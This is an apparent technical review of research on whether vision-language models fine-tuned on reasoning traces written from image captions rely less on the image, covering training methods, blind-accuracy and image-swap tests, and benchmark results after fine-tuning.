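# Reduced image reliance in vision-language models fine-tuned on reasoning traces written from captions

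## How reasoning traces are written from captions, and why that might weaken use of the image

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Since early 2025, many developers have trained such models to write long step-by-step solutions before answering, as text-only reasoning models do. Long solutions to problems with pictures are scarce, so developers often generate them from captions. One model writes a caption describing the picture, a text-only reasoning model solves the problem using the caption, and the developers pair the solution with the original picture as a training example. A solution made this way is called a *caption-bridged trace*. The model trained on it is the *student*, and the same model before that training is the *base model*.

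Training on traces written from captions might weaken *grounding*, which means that an answer depends on what the image shows. The student model might learn to reason fluently from its own earlier words and use the image less than the base model did. Reinforcement learning, which often follows, may or may not restore that use. A complete test would train copies of one base model on traces written from captions and on traces from another source, then test each copy with images removed or swapped, both before and after reinforcement learning. No published study appears to do all of this, so the available evidence comes from studies that each cover only part of it.

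### How an image enters a language model

A language model represents each token (a word or fragment of a word) as a vector, or list of numbers, and uses all the vectors so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Images must also be converted to vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to do this in a model called LLaVA. A pretrained image encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors Z, and a trainable matrix W converts them to the length of the model's word vectors, H = W · Z. The model receives the vectors in H, called *visual tokens*, alongside the text.

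Qwen2.5-VL, the base model in much of the work on this subject, follows the same plan with a few refinements (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*). The model resizes each picture so that its sides are multiples of 28 pixels, cuts it into patches 14 pixels square, and encodes the patches. It then joins each block of four neighbouring patches and passes the result through a small network, which outputs one vector the same size as a text token's. Each visual token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a diagram of 560 by 560 pixels becomes 400 visual tokens. The language model then handles these vectors like those of any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

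This design doesn't force the model to use the visual tokens. At each step, a mechanism called attention divides weight among the vectors for the visual tokens, the question and the text the model has already written. By the end of a 1,000-token solution, the model's own tokens outnumber the diagram's 400 visual tokens.

### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a picture, a question and a finished text, and adjusts the weights so that each token of the text becomes more probable given everything before it. For a picture v, a question q and a trace of T tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity to minimise is

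loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | v, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The formula counts every token of the trace equally, whether it is a length read from a diagram or the word "so". The model always predicts the next token from the correct earlier tokens, including those it would have got wrong when writing on its own.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The usual method here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several solutions to one question, and a rule gives each a reward r, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each solution then receives an advantage,

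A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes every token of a solution more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

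This kind of reward depends only on the final answer. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* that a model gets the same credit whether it reads the diagram or reaches the same number from language patterns, and that this credit is spread evenly over all the tokens in the solution. GRPO can therefore favour reading the image only where doing so makes a correct answer more likely.

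Developers often do a short round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, called a *cold start*, before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes using thousands of such examples to train the text-only model of the same name, after an earlier version without a cold start had produced solutions that were hard to read and mixed languages. A cold start for a vision-language model may use problems with or without images, and one that uses only problems without images is a *text-only cold start*.

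### From caption to trace

Text-only models were used to write training data about pictures before reasoning models existed. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 captions of photographs and the coordinates of the objects in them, and collected 158,000 examples. They wanted the answers in the conversational examples to sound "as if the assistant is seeing the image".

Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, applied the idea to long reasoning and called it "modality bridging". They wanted the doubts, checks and changes of course found in DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but DeepSeek-R1 accepts only text. So they gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, each picture with its question and correct answer, and had it write a rough description and solution. They then gave it that draft with the picture and question, and asked for a description containing every detail needed to answer. DeepSeek-R1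 solved the problem from this description. The team kept the traces whose final answer matched the known one, removed logically inconsistent ones by rule, and replaced some words to make the text coherent. They paired the remaining traces, about 200,000, with the original pictures and fine-tuned the student on them for two rounds before applying GRPO to about 10,000 mathematics problems.

Huang and colleagues use a bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati to show why the rough draft is needed. Without it, the description mentioned the axes and the bars but not the values. DeepSeek-R1 noted that the data were missing and considered 34.2, a figure apparently from memory. The fuller description, written with the draft, listed the values and singled out the bar for 2019, at 40.1, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 40.1. That description already contained the answer. The only visual work in the problem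 is finding the right bar and reading its height, and both happened before the trace began, which opens by referring to "the data points given".

An invented geometry problem makes the steps easier to follow. The picture shows a triangle ABC with a line from A down to a point D on the base. The question is: "What is the perimeter of triangle ABC?" A vision-language model writes this caption:

> Triangle ABC has a horizontal base BC. A segment from A meets BC at D, between B and C, with a right-angle mark at D. The labels are AB = 13, AD = 12 and DC = 9.

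The text-only model receives the caption and the question and writes:

> According to the description, AD is perpendicular to BC, with AB = 13, AD = 12 and DC = 9. In triangle ABD, BD² = 169 − 144 = 25, so BD = 5. In triangle ADC, AC² = 144 + 81 = 225, so AC = 15. Wait, is D between B and C? The caption confirms it, so BC = 5 + 9 = 14. The perimeter is 13 + 14 + 15 = 42.

The trace is kept because its answer, 42, matches the answer key. Cleaning changes "According to the description" to "In the figure", and "The caption confirms it" to "The figure confirms it". The student then trains on the triangle image, the question and the cleaned trace. The similar pipeline in *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also deletes references to the caption.

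### Reasons to expect weaker use of the image

The cleaned trace describes a second look at the figure, but DeepSeek-R1 checked the position of D by rereading a sentence. A student trained on the trace learns to write "The figure confirms it" and can do so without looking at the figure again. Words that signal checking are common in the data. Huang and colleagues counted 585,719 uses of "Wait" in their 200,000 traces, nearly three per trace, and 100,148 of "Check". They treat these counts as a sign of quality, and many of the checks must concern algebra. But none of them can show a solver going back to the picture for a detail it had missed, because DeepSeek-R1 had no picture.

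The largest reason these traces might weaken use of the image is that most of their tokens can be predicted from earlier text. In the triangle problem, the student needs the picture for the three lengths, the right angle and the place of D. Once the trace has stated those, 169, 25, 5, 15, 14 and 42 all follow from the earlier text, as do the later appearances of 13 and 9. Suppose a longer trace has 1,000 tokens, 30 of which need the picture, and ignoring the picture adds 2 nats to the loss on each of those 30. A token that had a probability of 0.9 would drop to about 0.12, but the average loss would rise by only 30 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.06 nats per token. The student could make up the difference by raising its typical probability on the other 970 tokens from 0.80 to 0.85, which it might do just by learning DeepSeek-R1's phrasing.

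The figure of 30 in 1,000 is invented but plausible. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) took model-written solutions to Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and measured how much the prediction of each token changed when they removed the picture. The most image-dependent tokens in each solution made up 3.2 per cent of all tokens (33,180 of 1,050,423) but accounted for 74.1 per cent of the total change. In the *Spotlight* study, Huang and colleagues made a related measurement on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, corrupting the picture instead of removing it, and found an average change of 0.09 per token. If they used natural logarithms, as is customary, this is the extra loss the model would have on its own text with the corrupted picture, and it is close to the invented 0.06. The dependent tokens were mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. *Not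 All Tokens See Equally* (2026) describes much the same pattern. All these measurements concern solutions that vision-language models wrote themselves. None of the studies measured DeepSeek-R1's traces, where long passages of self-checking could make the share even smaller.

If dilution weakens use of the image, then computing the loss only on tokens that the image helps predict should strengthen it. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) tested this kind of selective training on LLaVA-1.5 7B and found that the resulting model put a larger share of its attention on visual tokens than the ordinary version did. This result is in the direction the dilution argument predicts, although the training data were general instructions rather than long reasoning traces, and attention is only one sign of image use.

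Caption errors may weaken use of the image in a different way. The answer check removes an error only if it makes the final answer wrong. Suppose the question about the triangle had asked only for BD, and the captioning model had misread DC as 6. The trace would mention DC = 6, still reach BD = 5 correctly and pass the filter. The student would then train on a diagram that clearly shows 9 and a text that says 6, and the loss would lower the probability of the token that the diagram supports. Geometry seems prone to this problem. Chen and colleagues left one large geometry set out of their fine-tuning data because the captions kept containing invented details.

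### What the training loss can separate

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put the general worry into a proposition. (Their remedy is called TIDE.) Let H(A|Q) be the uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q alone, and H(A|Q,V) the uncertainty that remains once the image V is available too. The best possible model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A|Q), and the best that uses it has H(A|Q,V). The gap between them,

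H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A; V | Q),

is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Where questions give away their answers the gap is small, and a model that ignores the image is almost optimal. They conclude that the training loss "cannot identify grounding".

The proof does not fully support that wording. Whenever the image adds useful information, a model that uses it has lower loss, and a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would find that model. The practical argument therefore assumes that training is imperfect. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the language part of the model, heavily trained beforehand, starts so close to its best performance that little is left for the visual part to learn from. The gap also varies widely across their ten subject areas, where having the image raised accuracy by between 0.012 and 0.773.

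The proposition concerns answers, and a long trace differs from an answer in ways that both help and hinder learning to use the image. The information that the image adds to a trace is the sum of what it adds at each token. With the invented numbers, that is 60 nats for the whole trace, whereas a bare answer to a four-option question can hold at most about 1.4. A trace that writes out 13, 12 and 9 therefore gives the student more supervision in reading the diagram than a bare 42 does, but mixes it in with hundreds of tokens that don't require the diagram. The base model can already read diagrams, so this supervision only has to preserve the ability while training on the other 970 tokens changes the weights. Experiments are needed to show whether an average of 0.06 nats per token is enough.

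Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions with the correct images, then tested it on questions whose image they had replaced with a blank or an unrelated picture. The share of replies that went ahead as though the right image were present rose from 0.447 to 0.964. Accuracy with the correct image also rose, from 0.490 to 0.562, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown an improvement. The experiment supports only limited conclusions, because the training answers were not long traces and a model that fails to object to a blank may still read a real picture well. Instructing the model to answer directly, without any fine-tuning, also raised the share from 0.447 to 0.899, so much of the rise may come from a terse style of answering that leaves no room for a remark about the image.

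### The case for expecting no loss

The student still has to get the first facts from somewhere. It can't infer AB = 13 from the question "What is the perimeter of triangle ABC?", and training penalizes it each time it gets the 13 wrong. Because the picture is in the input, the correction can reach whatever weights connect the visual tokens to the text. The captions may also contain fewer errors than feared. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only reasoning model that received captions from the larger Qwen2.5-VL models instead of the pictures solved over 75 per cent of a broad set of problems. Traces built on captions of that quality would mostly start from true statements about the picture.

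How far this reply holds depends on whether the facts are in the question or the image. One problem in the *Spotlight* study states the 50-degree angle and the pair of parallel lines in the question, and only the diagram shows that two segments are radii of the circle. A student model could copy nearly everything from the question and guess the rest, since segments from the centre of a circle are usually radii. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about training sets in general, where a model can take this shortcut whenever the question and the broad content of the scene reliably predict the target. A model that does so uses the image only to identify the kind of problem.

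Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't penalize the student for the later errors that a misreading would cause. If the student assigns a low probability to 13, it is penalized only at that step, and the training procedure then supplies the correct 13 for all the steps that follow. When the student writes its own solution, misreading the 13 makes it get the perimeter wrong. GRPO scores the student's own solutions, so the misreading lowers the reward for the whole solution. This is the main theoretical reason to think that reinforcement learning could restore the use of the image that fine-tuning on traces had weakened, at least on problems where guessing is unlikely to earn the reward.

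### Three meanings of using the image

Claims that a model "uses the image less" often conflate three questions: whether it attends to the image, whether its answer changes when the image changes, and whether it learned from images during training.

*Visual attention*, the share of attention weight that falls on visual tokens, is the easiest measure to record. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that models attend strongly to the image mainly during the first few tens of generated tokens, then rely increasingly on their own text. A solver who copied the three lengths off the triangle and then did the algebra would show the same pattern. Average attention over a long trace can therefore be low even when the answer is fully grounded in the image. High average attention also doesn't prove that the weights affected the output.

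Testing whether an answer depends on the image requires changing or removing the image. *Blind accuracy* is the model's accuracy when the image is removed or blanked. An *image swap* replaces the image with another and keeps the question. *Visual dependence* measures how much the output probabilities change when the image is removed, so it can detect effects that don't show in the final answer. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) removed a substantial fraction of the visual tokens, and accuracy on a widely used benchmark barely fell. However, the model's internal support for an answer could already be weaker even when the answer stayed the same.

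Finding out what the student learned from images requires training again on the same traces with the images blanked or shuffled, then comparing the results. Tests on the finished model cannot settle the question, because a student that correctly changes its answer when the 13 on the triangle becomes a 20 may owe that ability entirely to the base model. What the student learns also depends on which weights the developers allow to change. Liu and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen. A student trained this way can learn to make better or worse use of the encoder's features, but the features themselves do not change.

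## Answering without the image: blind accuracy and shuffled pictures

A student can lose only as much reliance on the image as its base model had, and that amount depends heavily on the questions. When the base model already answers from the text, training on caption-bridged traces can reduce this reliance only slightly, and a test made of such questions could not detect the loss.

### Fine-tuning with the wrong pictures

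Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether mathematical vision-language models learn anything from the pictures in their training data. They retrained four models, G-LLaVA, MathLLaVA, MAVIS and MultiMath, on the LLaVA design with the same language model and image encoder, so the models differed mainly in their data. Each model trained on 665,000 general examples with correct pictures, then on 117,000 to about a million mathematics problems. They ran this last stage once with the correct pictures, once with the pictures shuffled among the problems, and once with no pictures. The test questions kept their own pictures, so the experiment measures what the models learned from images in training, not their blind accuracy.

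Shuffling or removing the training pictures barely changed the models' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. MultiMath, the strongest model, scored 40.1 per cent after training with correct pictures, 37.2 with shuffled ones and 36.4 with none, and no other model's accuracy fell further. G-LLaVA scored 35.2, 34.6 and 35.4 in the same three conditions. The team then repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, dropped from 79.2 to 46.2 with shuffled pictures and to 60.8 with none. The team concluded that mathematical models learn to answer mainly from text.

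The contrast with LLaVA-1.5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mathematical models had already trained on the general examples with correct pictures before the team altered anything, whereas LLaVA-1.5 trained on altered versions of those examples. The mathematical models could have read the test diagrams with a skill they already had. The averages also obscure a large effect on MathVista, a benchmark that mixes diagrams with charts and other images, where shuffling lowered MathLLaVA's score by 10.9 points and MultiMath's by 9.5.

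On GeoQA, a set of plane geometry questions, shuffling the training pictures raised MultiMath's score from 74.4 to 76.5. When Liu, Du and colleagues reordered the answer options, MultiMath gave the same answer as before on only 8.6 per cent of the questions, and was right both times on 7.1 per cent. A model that had worked out an angle would choose the same value wherever it appeared in the list. MultiMath seems to have learned which letter to give, which it can do without the diagram, and this helps explain why shuffling the pictures did not lower its score.

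The same study did measure blind accuracy, by running GPT-4o with and without the test pictures. Without them, its score fell by about 1 point on GeoQA, from 58.9 to 57.7 per cent, and by about 34 points on WeMath, another set of visual mathematics problems, from 68.3 to 33.9 per cent.

### One question, two pictures

Liu, Du and colleagues built the HC-M3D benchmark to get questions that need the picture. It has 1,851 multiple-choice items, mostly in plane geometry. Annotators checked each item and rewrote those that a reader could solve from the text alone. For example, one question stated that angle A of a triangle was 110 degrees, so they removed the measurement from the text and left it in the diagram. For 429 questions, they also made a second, similar picture that changes the correct answer, for instance by moving a point along a circle. These image swaps give 858 paired items.

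A model that ignored the pictures would keep its answer on every pair and never get both items right. The nine models that the team tested fell well short of that extreme, but also well short of reading the diagrams reliably:

| Model | Accuracy on paired items (%) | Both items right (%) | Same answer to both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-LLaVA | 41.5 | 15.2 | 52.2 |
| MathLLaVA | 37.2 | 8.4 | 75.3 |
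| MAVIS | 37.7 | 9.8 | 58.0 |
| MultiMath | 44.8 | 16.6 | 56.9 |
| InternVL2, 8B | 38.3 | 16.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 8B | 40.7 | 13.8 | 58.7 |
| InternVL2, 76B | 45.5 | 19.4 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, 76B | 48.3 | 20.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 19.1 | 42.0 |

Six of the nine models kept their answer on more than half of the pairs. GPT-4o changed its answer on 58 per cent of pairs but got both items right on 19.1 per cent, so about two thirds of the pairs with changed answers included at least one wrong answer. If success on one picture were independent of success on the other, its accuracy of 45.8 per cent would give about 21 per cent of pairs with both items right. A changed answer therefore does not show that a model read the diagram correctly, and the low figure for the smaller InternVL2 may partly reflect erratic answers.

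Training with correct pictures also made more difference on HC-M3D, adding 6 or 7 points compared with 3 or 4 on the average of the older benchmarks. MultiMath scored 49.2 per cent on the whole of HC-M3D after training with correct pictures, 42.3 with shuffled ones and 42.8 with none. It kept its answer on 56.9 per cent of pairs after training with correct pictures and 67.4 per cent after training with none. The models had therefore learned more from images than the older benchmarks could detect.

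The study left chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, to later work. MultiMath's data included worked solutions generated by GPT, but none of the four mathematical models was trained on the long, self-checking traces of a reasoning model. The results show that mathematical fine-tuning could leave the picture with little influence on a model's answers even before caption-bridged traces came into use.

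### Correcting blind accuracy for guessing

Raw blind accuracy overstates how much a model can do without the image, because some guesses are correct. For example, a model might score 50 per cent on four-option questions with the pictures and 25 per cent without them. Judging by the ratio of the two scores, it would seem to keep half of its ability without the pictures, but random guessing would also give 25 per cent, so it keeps none of that ability.

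Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this in an audit that precedes their reinforcement learning experiments. They define chance-corrected blind retention as

retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

For multiple-choice questions, chance is the average of 1/k, where k is the number of options. For free-form answers it is zero. A retention of 1 means that removing the image costs nothing, and 0 means that it removes everything above guessing. The audit covers Qwen2.5-VL-3B before any further training:

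| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MathVista, multiple choice | 0.725 | 0.512 | 0.332 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MathVista, free-form | 0.504 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

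BLINK, a set of visual perception tasks, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, have similar raw ratios but differ once chance accuracy is subtracted. On BLINK, the model beats chance by 0.032 without the image and by 0.116 with it. On MathVerse, the margins are 0.134 and 0.205. Dividing the unrounded margins gives 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse, and the 95 per cent intervals, 0.09 to 0.45 and 0.57 to 0.74, do not overlap.

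If a student built on this model stopped using pictures but guessed as well as the base model does without them, it would lose only about 7 points on multiple-choice MathVerse, compared with about 29 on MMStar. A stable MathVerse score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the student still uses the pictures, especially if better algebra also adds a few points.

Larger models also keep much of their accuracy without images, though less after correction for chance. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy when the images were removed from six benchmarks. These figures are not corrected for chance, but the paper gives the counts needed to correct them on three of the benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered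 829 of 1,730 correctly without the images (47.9 per cent) and 76.0 per cent with them. The raw ratio is 0.63, and the corrected retention is 0.45. On two medical and biological benchmarks with five options, GPT-5.1's corrected retention is 0.52 and 0.57. Gemini-3-Pro's corrected retention on the three benchmarks is between 0.25 and 0.35.

Fine-tuning can push blind performance much higher. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the radiologists and all the multimodal models they compared. The model could do this using only the wording of the questions and options, so a gain after fine-tuning on image questions need not come from the images.

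Other questions are very hard to answer without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6-astra at maximum effort on 522 visual reasoning tasks with the pictures and videos removed. The model passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts and 67 at least once, roughly what guessing on questions with two possible answers would produce. The wording of some questions still helped. When asked what had created a "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, the model correctly named a flash flood or debris flow, and cited exposed roots and uprooted trees that it had never seen.

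The correction depends on using the right value for chance. On HallusionBench, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, Ye and colleagues obtain a retention of 0.79 if chance is set to zero and −0.26 if it is set to one half. The correction also works only if the model beats chance with the image. Gemma-3 scored 0.135 on one multiple-choice pool where guessing would give 0.268, so the ratio is meaningless there.

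Counting refusals as errors lowers blind accuracy and makes the image look more important than it is. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5 per cent of MMStar questions without the images, against 10.3 per cent with them. The prompt also affects blind accuracy. In *Mirage*, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 of 30 MMMU-Pro subjects when the prompt did not mention the missing image than when the model was told the image was missing and asked to guess. A comparison of a student with its base model should therefore use the same prompt for both and report how often each declines to answer.

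### Swapping the object in a photograph

On simple questions about photographs, newer open models show the same pattern of relying on the image but keeping some answers when it changes. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues tested seven models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is present and in which yes and no are equally likely to be correct. The models scored between 0.94 and 0.98 with the photographs. When black pictures replaced them, six models fell to 0.50 or 0.51, and Gemma-3-12B fell to 0.57.

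In a variant that also allowed the answer "unknown", LLaVA-1.5 and the three Qwen3-VL models answered "no" to every question about the black picture. That answer is correct for a black rectangle, but it scores 50 per cent, the same as chance. The fall to chance therefore shows that the models respond to the image, but it does not show how they would answer without one.

Their entity-swap test is harder. They took photographs where the object in question was present, had an image editor replace it with something unrelated, and repeated the question. After filtering and manual checks, 117 photographs remained. The correct answer was now always no, but the models often went on answering yes:

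| Model | Share of yes answers, original photographs | Share of yes answers, after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.63 |

Four of the six models therefore changed most of their answers. The Qwen3-VL models did better than the older LLaVA-1.5, but larger Qwen3-VL models did no better than smaller ones. The test measures whether models can tell which objects are present and involves no long reasoning, so it gives a baseline for perception but not for solving geometry problems.

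### What an unchanged answer can prove

If a swap changes the correct answer but the model's answer stays the same, the altered detail did not decide the output, though the model may still have used the rest of the picture. For example, a batter on a baseball field makes a glove likely even after an editor has removed it. Lan, Sun and colleagues found signs of this effect when they covered objects instead of replacing them. Blacking out only the object's pixels lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of yes answers from 0.99 to 0.94, while blacking out the whole rectangle around it lowered the rate to 0.84. After the swap, the average log-odds of yes also fell, from 4.56 to 1.05, which still favours yes.

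The problem may also start in the image encoder. If the encoder produces nearly the same visual tokens for two diagrams that differ only in the position of one point, the language model can barely tell them apart. Liu, Du and colleagues suspected this and gave G-LLaVA additional encoders. Its general visual scores mostly rose, but its HC-M3D score fell from 45.4 to between 39.2 and 40.5. The added encoders therefore didn't fix the problem, and the result doesn't establish its cause.

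If a model gives the same correct answer after the image is removed, the text was sufficient for that answer, but the model may still have used the image when it had one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) accept that the output alone cannot show whether it did, and they treat matching answers with and without the image only as a proxy. They also suggest that a blind answer can come from either regularities in the text or visual content that the model has invented. Unchanged wrong answers are even less informative. On MMStar, Degtiarev and colleagues found 303 of 1,500 questions where three models together gained nothing from the image, but on 164 of these every model was wrong both with and without it. Those 164 questions may have been too hard for the models.

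Scoring pictures in pairs removes much of the ambiguity, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question cannot get both members of a pair right. Ye and colleagues built 600 pairs of coordinate plots that differ only in the position of a named point, and asked models for that position. Without the images, every model they tried scored zero. With the images, and before further training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got both members right on 45.5 per cent of pairs and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 76.8 per cent. These base models do use the image when a question can't be answered without it, so fine-tuning on caption-bridged traces could reduce that use.

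## Accuracy after training on traces written from captions

Nearly every developer reports a student model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, so this is the most plentiful evidence on whether traces written from captions weaken the student. The evidence is indirect, because a student can also lose accuracy by writing answers that are too long or that the scoring program can't read. In some experiments, though, the losses are very large.

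### The VLAA-Thinking data

The most fully documented case is VLAA-Thinking, the dataset that Chen, Tu and colleagues built for *SFT or RL?*. They made it in six steps:

1. The team collected pictures with questions and answers from nine existing datasets, which cover charts from scientific papers, scanned documents, photographs, geometry and computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes.
2. GPT-4o wrote a detailed caption of each picture. (The appendix names GPT-4 Turbo instead.) For three of the datasets, the team added text that came with the data, such as the instructions for drawing a scene.
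3. DeepSeek-R1 solved the question from the caption. Its prompt told it to answer as if it could see the picture and never to mention reading a caption.
4. GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced any remaining references to a "caption" or "description", so that "The description says" became "The image shows". The team dropped traces whose length changed by more than 15 words in this step.
5. A GPT model compared each final answer with the known one, and the team kept the matches.
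6. The team reserved traces containing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "double-check" for reinforcement learning, on the assumption that these words mark harder problems. The other traces went into the fine-tuning set.

The fine-tuning set has 126,413 traces. Of these, 46,969 are about everyday photographs and come directly from an earlier dataset, LLaVA-CoT, so only 79,444 were written from captions.

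The rewriting did not completely hide that the traces came from captions. In one published sample, the task is to count the objects left after removing all the balls from a scene. DeepSeek-R1's trace includes a check that there are "no other balls mentioned", and the rewritten version reads, "The image only refers to the sphere as a ball-like object." Someone looking at the picture would check it for other balls rather than for mentions of them.

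### Lower scores with more traces

Chen, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned four models, the 2B and 7B versions of Qwen2-VL and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and kept the image encoders frozen. They tested the students on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost a third of its average score after the smallest training set and more than half after the largest:

| Fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average score on six benchmarks |
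|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| 25,000 traces | 21.6 |
| 55,000 traces with self-reflective phrases | 21.3 |
| 126,000 traces | 12.7 |

The 25,000 traces were those that were hardest for two small Qwen models to predict. Across all four student models, training on this set lowered scores by an average of 32 per cent relative to the base model, and training on the full set lowered them by 47 per cent. The drop was no smaller for larger models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell by 52.5 per cent after training on the full set.

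The losses averaged 28.6 per cent on MathVision and MathVerse but reached 97.9 per cent for the Qwen2.5-VL models on the hardest tests, WeMath and DynaMath. Strict scoring explains part of this difference. DynaMath presents ten variants of each question, and its worst-case score gives credit only if the model answers all ten correctly, so a moderate drop in accuracy on single variants can cause a much larger drop in the score. If errors were independent, a model that gets 90 per cent of single variants right would earn credit on about 35 per cent of questions, and one that gets 70 per cent right would earn it on about 3 per cent.

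Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning did not restore the lost accuracy. The instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 19.8 after fine-tuning on 25,000 traces followed by GRPO, compared with 32.5 after GRPO alone and 28.8 before either step. The paper's headline "average 12.7% drop" is the gap between the first two scores, in percentage points, for this one model. For the version of Qwen2-VL-7B without instruction tuning, the gap was 5.0 points (30.7 to 25.7), so the average over both is 8.9. Even 5,000 traces before GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results by a reported 13.5 per cent compared with GRPO alone.

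### Pseudo reasoning paths

According to Chen, Tu and colleagues, a student that has learned to imitate the manner of a reasoning model explores fewer alternatives during reinforcement learning and so improves less. They use the term *pseudo reasoning paths* for solutions that copy the model's hesitations and changes of course without the useful checking that should accompany them. They describe the steps in these solutions as "prolonged, hesitant, less informative" and often wrong.

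The rewards during GRPO fit this account. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 traces began with an average reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the model without fine-tuning. It ended at only about 0.35, while the other model reached 0.5, and it wrote the longest responses. Models trained with GRPO alone, without traces, also began to write "wait" and "double-check", and the team regards these checks as authentic. The team found no direct relation between how often a model wrote such phrases and how well it scored.

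The fine-tuning results do not suggest that the self-reflective phrases themselves lowered accuracy. Students scored about the same after 55,000 traces with the phrases as after 25,000 without them, and much worse after 126,000 without them. The traces with the phrases therefore did no more harm than expected for that many traces, and perhaps less. The term also describes a style of writing that a text-only student could learn. A "wait" that DeepSeek-R1 wrote while rereading a caption may well be a pseudo check, but the team did not test whether the students' own checks used the image.

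### Other datasets on one base model

Training on other datasets of traces written from captions has lowered accuracy much less. In *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several datasets to compare them with the one used in their own training method, AVAR. One of these was R1-OneVision, whose developers also had a text model reason from image descriptions.

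Deng, Bansal and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLThinker by alternating fine-tuning with GRPO. For the first round, Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned the pictures, and a text-only model, QwQ-32B, wrote several solutions to each problem from the captions. They kept the shortest correct solution to each problem, which gave about 3,000 traces. Fine-tuning on these lowered accuracy on MathVista, and the GRPO that followed raised it by 5.2 per cent. In later rounds, they returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on traces that the previous round's model had written while seeing the pictures.

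The table gives the results of fine-tuning alone. MMMU tests college-level knowledge with pictures. Luo and colleagues use MMStar and HallusionBench to test perception. The vision-only version of MathVerse puts the whole question in the picture.

| Fine-tuning data | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse, vision only | MMMU | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 25.2 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 50.7 |
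| R1-OneVision | 63.3 | 26.3 | 39.7 | 49.9 | 54.9 | 43.8 |
| OpenVLThinker | 68.9 | 25.3 | 37.8 | 55.7 | 58.7 | 54.1 |
| AVAR's own traces | 70.6 | 32.9 | 43.5 | 55.2 | 61.1 | 55.3 |

Fine-tuning on R1-OneVision data raised the MathVision score slightly but lowered MMStar by 7.2 points and HallusionBench by 6.9. The MMStar drop amounts to 108 fewer correct answers out of 1,500 questions.

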